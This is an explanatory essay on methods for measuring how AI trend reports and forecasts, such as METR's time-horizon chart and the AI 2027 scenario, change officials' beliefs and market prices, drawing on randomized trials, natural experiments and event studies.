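No published trial seems to have tested AI trend reports on officials this way, but development economists have run such trials with other research. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran two experiments at conferences of Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021). Brazilian mayors control much of local policy, so they can act on a study if it convinces them.

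In the first experiment, 764 officials, about half of them mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their own municipality. They answered in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary. An extra year of high school in Brazil raises scores by about 0.2 SD. For each official, the researchers picked one of four real evaluations at random and gave its location and sample size. They then asked how many of 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States the official would give up to see its result. The number of tickets actually required was also random and usually zero, so 80 to 90% of officials saw the result whatever they had offered, rather than only the most interested.

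On average, the officials offered about 45 tickets, worth roughly $36, and 99% offered something. They offered 9% more for large studies than for small ones. After seeing the first result, they weighted their earlier estimate at about 0.59 and the study at 0.37, so an official who started with an estimate of 0.4 SD and saw a result of 0.2 SD would move to about 0.31 SD.

That calculation compares answers the same person gave minutes apart, and that person may have felt some pressure to change their estimate. Comparing officials who were randomly shown different studies is a stricter test. Those who saw a small Jamaican study ended with an average estimate of 0.51 SD, and those who saw a large American one ended at 0.35. The two groups were alike on average, so nearly all of that gap comes from which study they saw.

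Individual responses varied a lot around these averages. About 28% of officials didn't change their estimate, and 15% moved away from the result, though some of this is due to rounding answers to the nearest 0.1. Officials also gave too little weight to sample size. Under a simple model of rational learning, they should have given the Colombian study 10.9 times as much weight as the Jamaican one, relative to their earlier beliefs, because it was 10.9 times as large, but they gave it 1.8 times as much.

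Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, ran a similar experiment with 400 policymakers, aid staff and researchers, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. Participants spread probabilities over the possible effects of a school programme, saw two invented results, and did it again. The weight they gave the new evidence was

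k = (new estimate − old estimate) / (evidence − old estimate)

A *k* of 0 means the reader ignored the evidence, and a *k* of 1 means the reader adopted it completely. If Ines expects a time horizon of 6 hours, METR publishes an estimate of 16 hours and her *k* is 0.37, she revises her estimate to 9.7 hours.

Vivalt and Coville randomly varied whether the results were better or worse than the participant expected. Good news raised *k* by 0.17 in one analysis. When they kept only answers with *k* between 0 and 1, the increase was only 0.08, which could be chance. Hjort and colleagues found no bias toward good news in Brazil, so it is doubtful that officials in general believe good news more readily. It is also unclear what would count as good news in an AI forecast, since an investor and a safety regulator might disagree.

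Other results are more useful to organisations like METR. Participants who said they knew the research well typically changed their views less, as Karl would. Participants also reacted too little to the width of confidence intervals, though this result was noisy. They did better when they saw sample sizes instead. METR could present the wide intervals on its chart differently to randomly chosen groups of readers, and ask each group how sure they are that one model beats another.

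In the same experiment, 308 of the participants divided some aid money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and the researchers carried out one person's choice, drawn at random. When the results participants saw for cash transfers were one percentage point higher, they gave cash transfers 7.1 percentage points more of the money. Wider intervals reduced that share by 8.4 points, so people took some account of uncertainty when money was involved.

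### From a briefing to a policy

The second Brazilian experiment measured whether officials changed a policy. Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a 2016 convention to a 45-minute session on tax reminder letters. A presenter explained studies showing that the letters get more people to pay on time and gave the mayors a short written summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and asked whether they sent reminders.

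Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came. Comparing them with everyone else would be a mistake, because younger and college-educated mayors were more likely to attend and might have adopted the letters anyway. The researchers instead compared all the invited municipalities with all the others, then scaled up the difference to allow for the mayors who stayed away:

effect of attending = difference between the two groups / difference in attendance

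They estimated that attending raised the use of reminders by 10.3 percentage points from a base of about 32%, though the 95% interval ran from about zero to 21 points. That implies the invited group as a whole was only about four points ahead, or roughly 34 more municipalities using reminders for 881 invitations.

Beliefs changed too. Mayors heard at the session that letters raise tax compliance by about 12%. More than a year later, estimates from municipalities whose mayors attended were about 20% closer to that figure than estimates from the control group. This was true of tax officials as well as mayors. The tax officials had not been invited, so somebody in the town hall had probably passed the findings on, as Ines's colleague did with Epoch AI's data.

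Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that recommending the letters without evidence would have worked as well. Testing that would take a third group of mayors who were told to send letters but weren't shown the evidence. The session had no effect on another common tax policy, discounts for paying on time, which makes it less likely that the session worked just by reminding mayors to care about taxes.

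A similar session on METR's chart would probably change fewer policies. Reminder letters are cheap, uncontroversial and easy to copy from a template, and Brazilian mayors badly wanted revenue at the time. An energy ministry might change its plans for data centres because of a doubling time for AI abilities, but it would have no template to copy, and the change would take several more steps of reasoning and far more money.

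### Showing people AI forecasts

Experiments with AI forecasts have mostly used members of the public. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes how the researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. In March 2024, three groups read that experts expected job-threatening AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read no forecast.

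People who read that the change was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than people who read a distant date. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, which is odd because a threat 36 years away should worry people less than one two years away. This result could be due to chance. When three forecasts are each compared with the same control group and none has any effect, the probability that at least one comparison passes the usual 5% test is up to 14%.

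Menon concludes that Americans' beliefs about automation are stubborn. But the experiment can't distinguish people with stubborn beliefs from people who had already heard similar forecasts. By March 2024 the control group had lived through more than a year of headlines about ChatGPT, so the experiment measured the effect of one more forecast. It would also have missed small effects. If the groups were equal, at about 610 people each, the smallest difference it could reliably detect between two of them was about 0.16 SD.

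The views of people who work in the field are at least as hard to change. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), people with master's-level knowledge of machine learning, or at least a year's work in it, rated statements about AI before and after a short reading. None of the readings changed their views significantly. Participants also rated how convincing they found the text. That question is worth copying because, among readers whose views don't change, it helps separate those who probably agreed already from those who rejected the text.

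A Harvard survey that had no control group found bigger changes. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled an audience before and after a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave the talk, and Kestin questioned him on stage. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

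Kestin and Soares report that the data are 3,734 times as likely under their best-fitting upward shift as under no tendency to shift. This rules out random variation but not politeness towards a speaker in the room, as they acknowledge. They could easily have created a comparison group by randomly assigning half the audience to answer only before the talk and the other half only after. Nobody would then see the questions twice, although politeness would remain a problem. This design needs many more people, however. If estimates vary with an SD of 25 points, detecting a six-point shift takes about 270 people in each half, and the whole audience was about 180.

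Answering a survey commits people to nothing, so a good experiment also measures behaviour. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment on AI and jobs with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and also recorded whether participants signed petitions on Change.org. An experiment with officials might record whether they ask for a follow-up meeting.

### Months of argument

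A few minutes of reading may not be enough to change a considered opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute gave people much longer in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants forecast threats to humanity, working first individually, then in teams, and finally in teams that mixed superforecasters with specialists. The organisers rewarded them for good forecasts and for explanations that persuaded others.

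The AI specialists and the superforecasters barely converged. At the end, the specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was about 3%, roughly eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other threat in the tournament.

In 2023 the Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed, half worried about AI and half sceptical. After eight weeks of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from about 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from about 0.1% to 0.12%. Participants learned more about why they disagreed, which is conceptual use, but a survey of probabilities hardly measures this.

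Neither project had a group that forecast without hearing the other side's arguments, so even the small changes are hard to interpret. GPT-4 came out shortly before the second project and may have raised forecasts on its own. If the worried group would otherwise have gone up to 30%, the discussion lowered its forecast by ten points, not five. Randomly withholding the other side's arguments from some participants until the end would have shown how much the discussion changed forecasts.

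### Influence without a citation

Neil Thompson and Douglas Hanley found a way to detect readers who never cite what they read. They had chemistry students write a few dozen Wikipedia articles on topics the encyclopedia didn't cover, then published a random half and held back the rest. They compared the wording of both sets with that of later papers in chemistry journals.

The language of the journal papers became more similar to the Wikipedia articles Thompson and Hanley had published, relative to those they had held back. They estimated that Wikipedia shaped roughly one word in every several hundred in related papers. Chemists rarely cite Wikipedia, so a citation count would have missed almost all of this influence. The held-back articles account for what chemists would have written anyway, since a topic that was becoming fashionable was equally likely to be in either half.

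The similar wording shows that the articles reached the chemists, perhaps through other people's papers, but not that they changed anyone's beliefs or choice of experiments. The articles also covered topics that had no existing encyclopedia entry, so they filled a bigger gap than another report on AI progress would.

Epoch AI could use the same design for its Data Insights. It would prepare a batch, publish a random half immediately, hold the rest for six months, and search newspapers, think tank reports and policy documents for each article's main figure. Suppose the figure, or something very close, turns up for 10% of the held-back articles and 30% of the published ones. About 60 articles in each half would be enough to detect a difference that large. The held-back articles would be less timely, so Epoch should leave out anything urgent. It would also have to avoid sharing the held-back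 figures in talks or with clients.

### How far the results carry

Experimenters show participants the report, but most officials don't see it. If reading it moves an official by five points and only 4% of officials come across it, the average effect across all officials is 0.2 points. The 4% who find it themselves may also differ from the people in the experiment. They may learn less, or they may learn more because they have a decision to make that week.

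People who agree to take part aren't typical either. In the workshops that Vivalt and Coville visited, 31% of eligible attendees completed the survey, mostly because the breaks were too short to survey more of them. When they emailed past attendees, 10% took part. Both groups had gone to a week-long event about evaluating policies, so they were probably more receptive to evidence than the average official.

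Many of the changes were also measured almost immediately. In the first Brazilian experiment, officials gave new estimates minutes after seeing a result, and the Harvard audience answered straight after the talk. Of the experiments here, only the reminder-letter experiment looked for changes in belief more than a year later, which is a good reason to trust it more than the others despite its wide interval.

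A trial can't show what officials would believe if METR had never started, however large the sample or long the follow-up, because the control group has also read newspapers that quote METR. A trial of one METR report could therefore find a small effect even if METR had changed what everyone thinks. Holding back articles, as Thompson and Hanley did, comes closer to showing what would happen without the work, but only for one article at a time.

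### A trial for a trend report

METR or Epoch AI could run a useful trial with legislators' offices. The trial would recruit from the 50 state legislatures, which have more than 7,000 members, because the US Congress has only 535 voting members, too few for the trial.

The researchers would first ask offices to sign up for two briefings, one on AI trends and one on an unrelated subject such as water policy. Once an office agrees, its technology adviser answers the baseline questions. A computer then pairs offices of the same party and similar size and randomly picks one of each pair to get the AI briefing in January and the water briefing in May. The other office gets them in the opposite order. In April, before the second briefing, both offices answer the questions again. Because every office gets both briefings, none has a reason to drop out over its assignment.

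The main question would be, "What is the chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to complete half of the software projects that take a skilled person a month?" METR's data are relevant to the answer, but people could answer without having heard of METR. The baseline could also include questions from *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023. A question on something the briefing doesn't cover, such as future interest rates, would show whether people were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

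The number of offices needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² × (1 − r²) / δ²

Here σ is the SD of the answers, δ is the smallest effect worth detecting, and *r* is the correlation between an adviser's baseline and later answers. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size δ. The table assumes that the answers have an SD of 20 points, that the briefing shifts attendees' answers by five points, and that *r* is 0.7.

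| Design | Offices needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Everyone attends, no baseline question | 251 |
| Everyone attends, with a baseline question | 128 |
| The same, but a quarter don't answer in April | 171 |
| With a baseline question, but only 40% attend | 800 |

The baseline question halves the required sample because it removes differences that existed before the briefing. Without it, the trial would need about 250 participants per group, the number planned for each main group in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a survey experiment in the AEA RCT Registry. The last row shows why offices should agree to attend before random assignment. In Brazil, mayors were invited after assignment, and 62% of those invited stayed away.

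Allowing for missing answers, the trial needs 342 offices. If 10% of offices sign up, as with the emailed workshop attendees, the researchers would have to email about 3,420, which is a large but not unreasonable number. However, offices talk to each other. If a fifth of the control group picks up the briefing's content by April, the measurable effect falls from five points to four, and the trial needs about 530 offices.

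To find out whether offices used the AI handout, the researchers could search each office's speeches, newsletters and bills. The handout could give one true figure in an unusual form, such as 719 minutes for the time horizon that METR lists as 11 hours 59 minutes. An office that repeated the figure in that form would suggest that it came from the handout. Such traces will be rare. If 4% of control offices mention AI trends in writing during those three months, a trial with 342 offices could reliably detect a rise only if it reached about 12%.

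The staggered schedule also limits how long the comparison can last, because after May both groups have had the AI briefing. To find out whether the effect lasts a year, the researchers would need a third group that waits a year for the briefing, and fewer offices will sign up if they might have to wait that long.

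## Natural experiments around releases

METR couldn't measure its chart's effect on investors by withholding the chart from a random half of them. But accidents occasionally keep research from some readers or determine exactly when they see it. Researchers can treat such an accident much like a randomized trial, provided that nothing else happened to those readers at the same time.

### The newspaper strike of 1978

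Scientists cite a study more often if newspapers have covered it. The coverage may bring the study to their attention, or reporters may pick studies that scientists would have cited anyway. The sociologist David Phillips and three colleagues separated the two explanations in a 1991 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

Phillips and his colleagues took articles that the same journal had published in 1979 and compared those covered by the New York Times with others of the same type in the same issue. The covered articles received 72.8% more citations in the first year after publication, according to Dunwoody in *Research on Reporting*. They received more citations in each of the ten years that the researchers checked.

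A strike at the New York Times in 1978 provided a comparison. For about 12 weeks, from August to November, the paper produced a reduced edition for the record but didn't sell it to the public. Reporters still chose medical studies to cover, but almost nobody read the articles. The studies they chose in those weeks received no more citations than the ones they passed over.

gap in normal weeks = effect of selection + effect of publicity

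gap in strike weeks = effect of selection

The articles reporters chose during the strike weren't cited more than others. They would have been if reporters were simply good at spotting important research, so publicity probably explains most of the 72.8% gap. Phillips and his colleagues also checked that a few heavily cited articles weren't responsible for the gap. When they counted only citations in five leading journals, the gap grew to 92.7%.

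UCSD (1991), the university where Phillips worked, overstates the evidence when it says the strike comparison "disproves" the idea that the Times merely picked articles that would have been highly cited anyway. Twelve weeks of one journal contain few covered articles, and *How open science helps researchers succeed* describes the study as small, so a modest effect of selection could easily have gone unnoticed. Reporters may also have chosen articles less carefully when nobody would read their coverage, which would make publicity look more important than it is.

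The result is still unusually good evidence that publicity affects even specialists. Dunwoody gives the example of the sociologist Laurel Walum, who received requests for information after the Times reported on her conference paper. More of the requests came from other sociologists than from any other group, although Walum didn't consider the paper her most important work.

Without a strike, researchers have struggled to repeat the test. *How do the media report cancer research?* looked for a similar effect of BBC coverage. The researchers acknowledged that the counterfactual was harder to establish, and they had to compare each paper's citations with the number typical of its journal. *Correlations between the selection of topics by news media and scientific journals* found that, in over half of cases, journals published more articles on a topic after a paper on it had received heavy media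 coverage. But journalists and scientists may both have been following a subject that was already becoming fashionable.

### How an event study works

To study investors' reactions, researchers can use prices, which reflect the responses of many readers within minutes. An event study compares a price just after an event with what it would probably have been without the event. Suppose a research firm publishes a report on Tuesday saying that AI will soon replace accounting software. Shares in Calder, an invented company that sells such software, fall 6% that day, while the market falls 1.5%.

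1. **Choose the window.** This is the period over which the report could have affected the price. Here it is Tuesday alone. A longer window allows for slow readers and early leaks, but it also lets in more unrelated news.
2. **Estimate the expected return.** The researcher looks at, say, the previous 120 trading days and fits a line: expected return = *a* + *b* × market return. For Calder, *a* is 0.02% and *b* is 1.3, so Calder usually moves somewhat more than the market. Its expected return on Tuesday is 0.02% − 1.95% = −1.93%.
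3. **Subtract.** The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one: −6% − (−1.93%) = −4.07%.
4. **Test for significance.** Calder's abnormal returns in the earlier period had a standard deviation of 1.6%. Tuesday's was 2.5 times as large, and chance alone produces a ratio beyond about 2 on roughly one day in 20.

On Wednesday the market rises 0.5% and Calder rises 1.4%, 0.73 percentage points more than expected. The cumulative abnormal return over the two days is −3.34%. The two-day standard deviation is 1.6% × √2 = 2.26%, so the ratio falls to about 1.5, which is no longer significant. A researcher who chooses the window after seeing the prices can therefore choose whether the result is significant.

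Adding more companies helps less when their returns move together. If ten software companies all fall on the same Tuesday, they are probably reacting to the same thing, so they don't provide ten independent tests. Suppose each company's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 1.6%. The standard deviation of the ten-company average would be 0.5% if the returns were uncorrelated, but 1.2% if the correlation between each pair were 0.5.

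Even a significant abnormal return shows only that something surprised investors about Calder on Tuesday. If Calder's finance director resigned that morning, the method can't separate the effect of the resignation from that of the report. Conversely, if most investors had already reached the report's conclusion, as Karl had from public data, the price wouldn't move even if they all read and believed the report.

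### Citrini's fictional crisis

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written with Alap Shah. The 7,000-word scenario is set in June 2028, when AI agents have replaced large numbers of office workers and consumer spending has collapsed. Citrini said the scenario was not a prediction.

On Monday the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell more than 800 points. DePorre (2026) reported that only 27% of stocks rose and called the scenario the primary reason for the selling. Small (2026) reported in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* that the software companies Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each fell more than 9% and that IBM fell 13%.

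The Sunday release helps a little because American stock markets were closed, so Friday's closing prices can't include any reaction to the scenario. But Monday's prices reflect all the news from the weekend and Monday.

| Rival cause | When it happened | Shares it should affect most |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's efforts to keep his tariffs | Over the weekend and on Monday | The market as a whole, especially companies that trade abroad |
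| Anthropic's tool for finding security flaws in code | The Friday before | Security companies such as CrowdStrike and Zscaler |
| Anthropic's announcement about updating old COBOL software | Monday | IBM, whose mainframe computers run much of that software |
| Fear that AI would replace office work | Building for months | Software and business services |

A TheStreet Pro columnist wrote that the financial media spent most of Monday blaming tariffs for the market's fall. The columnist accepted that tariffs had done some damage but thought fears about AI had done more. The sizes of the falls support this view, because tariffs are unlikely to hit software companies harder than other companies. If the market's fall would normally have taken Datadog down 2%, the other seven points of its drop are abnormal, and tariffs probably explain little of them.

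However, those seven points measure fear of AI, and Citrini was only one source of that fear. Earlier in February, the AI executive Matt Shumer had published an essay urging office workers to be afraid, and it had 85 million views on X by the end of the month, according to Fortune (2026). DePorre also wrote that the market was already nervous after AI fears had hit one industry after another.

The Citrini post probably caused a good part of Datadog's abnormal fall, since Datadog mainly sells tools for monitoring software and had no obvious bad news of its own. It probably caused less of the falls at CrowdStrike and Zscaler, and very little of IBM's. The Dow's 800-point fall isn't separate evidence from IBM's 13% fall, because the Dow includes IBM. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) describes the dip as perhaps "partly caused" by the post, which seems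 about right.

It is also unclear what the sellers learned. An investor who found the scenario absurd might still have sold on Monday morning, expecting others to panic. That investor learned something about other investors but nothing about AI. If such selling drove the fall, prices should have recovered within days without any new information about AI, whereas the loss should have lasted if investors had changed their minds about AI.

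Researchers can also test the effect of a rebuttal. Three days after the fall, Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published an argument that Citrini had misunderstood economics (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). If the scenario had pushed software shares down, a convincing rebuttal should have raised them relative to the market. But the rebuttal was a response to the fall, so any rise might have been a recovery already under way.

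Selection also contributes to the attention Citrini gets. ForkLog counted 24.4 million views of Citrini's post on X, less than a third of Shumer's total, but Shumer's post is not associated with a comparable one-day fall. If 20 essays about AI go viral in a year, and each has a 5% chance of being followed the next day by a sharp market fall by coincidence, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to have caused the fall. A fair study would list every AI essay above some number of views before looking at any prices, then average the abnormal returns.

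### The report on failed AI pilots

On Monday 18 August 2025, articles spread about a report from Project NANDA, a research group at MIT, which concluded that about 95% of organisations were getting no return from their generative AI projects. The next day, shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell about 3.5%, and shares in the software company Palantir fell more than 9%.

The evidence that the report caused this fall is weaker than the evidence that Citrini caused the fall linked to it. The report was dated July, so the relevant event was the press coverage. A few days before that coverage, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told reporters that investors were overexcited about AI. OpenAI had released GPT-5 on 7 August to a lukewarm reception. Investors were also waiting for a speech on Friday by the chair of the Federal Reserve, which could change expectations about interest rates and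 therefore the value of expensive technology shares. A short-seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls) had also just attacked Palantir's valuation.

All these causes would push the same shares in the same direction, so comparing companies helps less than it does for Citrini. The case that the report caused the fall would be much stronger if trading records showed that AI shares began to fall within minutes of a prominent article about it. Without that evidence, we can reasonably credit the report with giving nervous investors a memorable number, and perhaps with a small part of Tuesday's fall. Daily prices can't show whether the fall would have happened on Wednesday anyway.

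### Bond yields and model releases

Researchers have applied event studies much more carefully to the release of AI models, but these studies measure responses to the technology itself rather than to forecasts of it. The July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, by Andrews and Farboodi, examines yields on US government bonds, roughly the interest rate the government pays to borrow, around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi chose bonds because a share price can move for reasons specific to a company, while long-term bond yields reflect expectations about the whole economy.

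Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Outsiders sometimes get early access to models, so information may have leaked. For example, METR received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did.

Because many releases came close together, Andrews and Farboodi fitted all the windows at once with a regression that adds up the effects of overlapping releases. To judge significance, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and counted how often these produced changes as extreme as those around the real releases. After correcting for the many bonds they tested, this happened about 4% of the time for windows of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% for windows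 of 30. A stricter test that shifts the yield data in time gave 8% and 15%.

They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier near the time of 17 releases and later near the time of 13. Yields fell significantly only around the first group.

The fall in interest rates is odd because, in standard theory, rates rise when people expect to be much richer or fear that humanity won't survive, since both give them less reason to save. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, to explain the fall in a simple model, the average release would have to cut expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or nearly 1.5 points over 30 releases. They consider that surprisingly large and discuss alternatives, such as AI gains going mostly to wealthy people who save a lot and buy bonds.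 The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests that faster growth makes government debt safer. But the price of insurance against a US default didn't change much around the releases, which counts against that explanation.

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models, which anyone can download, for a total of 47 releases. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one, so the average over all releases was close to zero. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later. The current version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covers more recent dates, and they report broadly similar results when they add releases from Meta and DeepSeek. With so few releases, the disagreement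 may take years to settle.

The list of release dates is the most useful part of this work for anyone studying forecasts. Only about ten of the roughly 250 trading days in 2025 were more than 15 trading days from a major release on the list. A researcher looking for the effect of an Epoch AI report that year would therefore nearly always have been studying a period when a new model might also have been affecting prices. For instance, press coverage of the MIT report began seven trading days after GPT-5 came out.

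Andrews and Farboodi also found that Nvidia's share price and the S&P 500 index mostly moved around releases as they did around random dates. A New York Times article republished by The Star repeats a joke that METR's chart is holding up the global stock market. If the releases don't consistently move Nvidia's shares, a chart that measures the same models weeks later is unlikely to move them visibly. The chart could still influence investors gradually, which an event study of a few weeks wouldn't detect.

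### AI 2027, a release without prices

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025. No share price tracks belief in the scenario, and prices that week could not have isolated its effect anyway. President Trump had announced sweeping tariffs the evening before, and American shares had one of their worst days in years on the day of publication. Several AI models were also released around that time. Google released Gemini 2.5 on 25 March, Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April and o3 on 16 April.

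A researcher can still compare other measures before and after 3 April.

| Measure | What AI 2027 might have changed | What else could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for "AI 2027" | Almost all of the increase | Little, apart from unrelated uses of the phrase |
| Searches for "AGI" | Some of the increase | Four new models in about three weeks |
| Press articles about AI risk | Articles that discuss the scenario | New models, and tariff news taking up space |
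| Official statements on AI | Talk of AI automating its own research | Trade disputes, existing worries about China |
| Metaculus median for general AI | An earlier date | New models, and tariffs pushing it later |

Coverage that names AI 2027 is easy to attribute to it. Within weeks of the scenario's release, its authors had appeared on the New York Times' podcast Hard Fork and on Glenn Beck's show, and had given talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI, according to the AI Futures Project. These appearances couldn't have happened without the scenario, though the podcasts might have invited somebody else to talk about AI. Another writer, Yitzi, used AI 2027 as the starting point for an alternative in which a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay AI, a response that a new model release couldn't have produced.

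Official actions are much harder to attribute. In the same weeks, the Trump administration moved against sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China. AI 2027 is partly about a race between the United States and China, so a careless comparison could credit the scenario with the decision. Officials had already argued about chip exports for years, though, and the AI Futures Project mentions the decision only as a sign that the administration sometimes takes good advice on AI. Vice President Vance said he had read the paper seven weeks after its release, by which time he could have heard similar ideas from many people.

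Metaculus seems to offer the closest thing to a market price, since it records a dated median forecast from over 1,900 people. But a median moves little when only a few of them change their dates. If 100 forecasters read AI 2027 and 50 of them switched from a date later than the median to a much earlier one, the new median would be at about the 47th percentile of the old distribution, perhaps a few months earlier. A shift that small could easily be lost among the ordinary changes in a month when several new models come out.

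The choice of question matters too. The question Andrews and Farboodi used requires a single system with general robotic abilities, whereas AI 2027 mainly concerns coding and AI research, so a reader could accept the scenario's argument without changing their forecast. Forecasts on another question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, had been above 95% since autumn 2023 and could hardly rise. A question about when AI will automate most of the work at an AI company would be a better test.

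Tariffs could also have hidden an effect of AI 2027 by pushing forecasts later. The writer Azeem Azhar estimated that they might raise the cost of an advanced AI data centre by 15 to 17% or more. The AI Futures Project replied that the computation used for the largest models grows about fourfold a year, so the delay would be a few months at most. At that rate, a 16% increase in cost amounts to about six weeks of growth (ln 1.16 / ln 4 = 0.11 years). But forecasters who feared a recession might have expected a longer delay. If AI 2027 moved the median three months earlier and the tariffs moved it three months later, the recorded median would not have changed.

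The evidence therefore supports crediting AI 2027 with the discussion that names it, but not with any general change in official policy, forecasts or the public's interest in AI during April 2025.

### Better natural experiments

A stronger design needs some readers who saw the work and similar readers who didn't, for reasons unconnected with their interest in AI. The calculation, known as difference-in-differences, is

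effect = (change among the exposed) − (change among the unexposed)

Translations released at different times can provide both a treated group and a comparison group. Suppose a report comes out in English in March, in Polish in June and in Portuguese in September. Between May and August, the share of Polish newspaper articles on AI that mention AI automating its own research rises from 4% to 9%. In Brazil it rises from 5% to 7%. New models affected both countries, so subtracting Brazil's rise gives an estimated effect of 5 − 2 = 3 percentage points for the Polish translation. Brazil should catch up after the Portuguese version appears in September. The comparison is weaker if volunteers translated the report into Polish first because Poles were already more interested. It also misses the English version's effect on the many Brazilian journalists who read English.

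**Paywalls** can create a natural experiment when a newspaper allows, say, five free articles a month. Someone who clicks on an article about METR's chart as their fifth can read it, while someone who clicks on it as their sixth is asked to subscribe. People on either side of the limit have similar reading habits, and chance largely decides which article comes sixth. The newspaper could survey both groups a week later. Some of the people it turned away will have found the news elsewhere, so the difference between the groups would understate the effect of reading the article.

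Outages are usually too short to be useful, but a failed newsletter delivery can be. If a fault stopped one issue of Epoch AI's newsletter from reaching half of its 10,300 subscribers, and the fault depended only on which server handled each address, Epoch could compare how often the two halves downloaded the data behind that issue. If the fault affected only government addresses, the comparison would be worthless, because officials differ from other subscribers. Newspapers create a similar natural experiment when editors drop a finished article for lack of space. As in the 1978 strike, a reporter has chosen the research but the public never sees the article. An archive of dropped articles about AI research would provide a good control group, as long as editors hadn't dropped them because they were dull.

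**Embargoes** let journalists or officials see a report before the public does. If an official gets an advance copy on Monday and the report appears on Thursday, press coverage of it can't explain a change in her forecast by Wednesday. A researcher would compare her with officials who didn't get an advance copy. Producers usually choose recipients who are influential or friendly, so they should pick some by lot to make the comparison fairer. An embargo also commits the producer to a release date in advance, which makes it less likely that the release is timed in response to the news.

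**Scheduled updates** to a chart would suit investors best. Suppose METR announced that it would update its chart at 10 a.m. on the first Tuesday of every other month. A researcher could ask investors on Monday what they expected, and then measure prices from 9:55 to 10:30, a window short enough to exclude most other news:

price change = *b* × (published time horizon − expected time horizon) + noise

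If investors expect 12 hours and METR publishes 16, shares in chip makers should rise within that half-hour. They should fall if METR publishes 9 hours and not move if it publishes 12. A *b* close to zero over many updates would suggest that investors don't trade on the chart, although they might already have worked out the result from their own tests.

METR's correction of March 2026 is even more useful in one respect, because it changed the published figures while the AI models stayed the same, so any reaction to it must have been a reaction to the figures. If a fund rebuilt its forecast that week, that would be good evidence that it relies on METR's data. The correction was small and attracted little attention, so a lack of reaction would be weak evidence that nobody uses the data.

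Researchers can compare **exposed and unexposed companies** using reports that have already come out. Citrini named particular companies in its scenario, so a researcher could match each with a similar company it didn't mention. If the named companies fell 7% more than the market and the others 6%, general fear of AI would explain most of the fall, and being named would explain about one percentage point. Citrini probably named the companies it considered most vulnerable, and other investors may have agreed, so even that point is an upper estimate unless the matching is very good.

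### Releases timed to the news

All of these designs fail if the producer always publishes at the same time as other relevant news. Suppose a new model raises investors' forecasts by three points and METR's report on it raises them by one. If METR always publishes on the day of the model's release, a researcher sees only the four-point total, which would be the same if the model contributed nothing and the report contributed four. Studying more releases won't help, because each one shows only the combined effect.

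Producers have good reasons to release related findings together. Dunwoody describes two teams of scientists who had implanted parts of the human immune system in mice and were due to publish a week or two apart. The team with the later date persuaded its journal to lift the embargo early so that reporters would cover both results at the same time. As a result, nobody could tell how much attention the second paper would have received by itself.

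Varying the delay between release and report solves the problem, as long as the delay doesn't depend on the result. If METR published surprising figures sooner than dull ones, the early reports would seem more influential only because they contained bigger surprises. METR could avoid this by tossing a coin when it finishes each evaluation to decide whether to publish that week or three weeks later. It would have to exempt urgent results, such as evidence that a model was dangerous, which are probably the ones funders would most like to know about.
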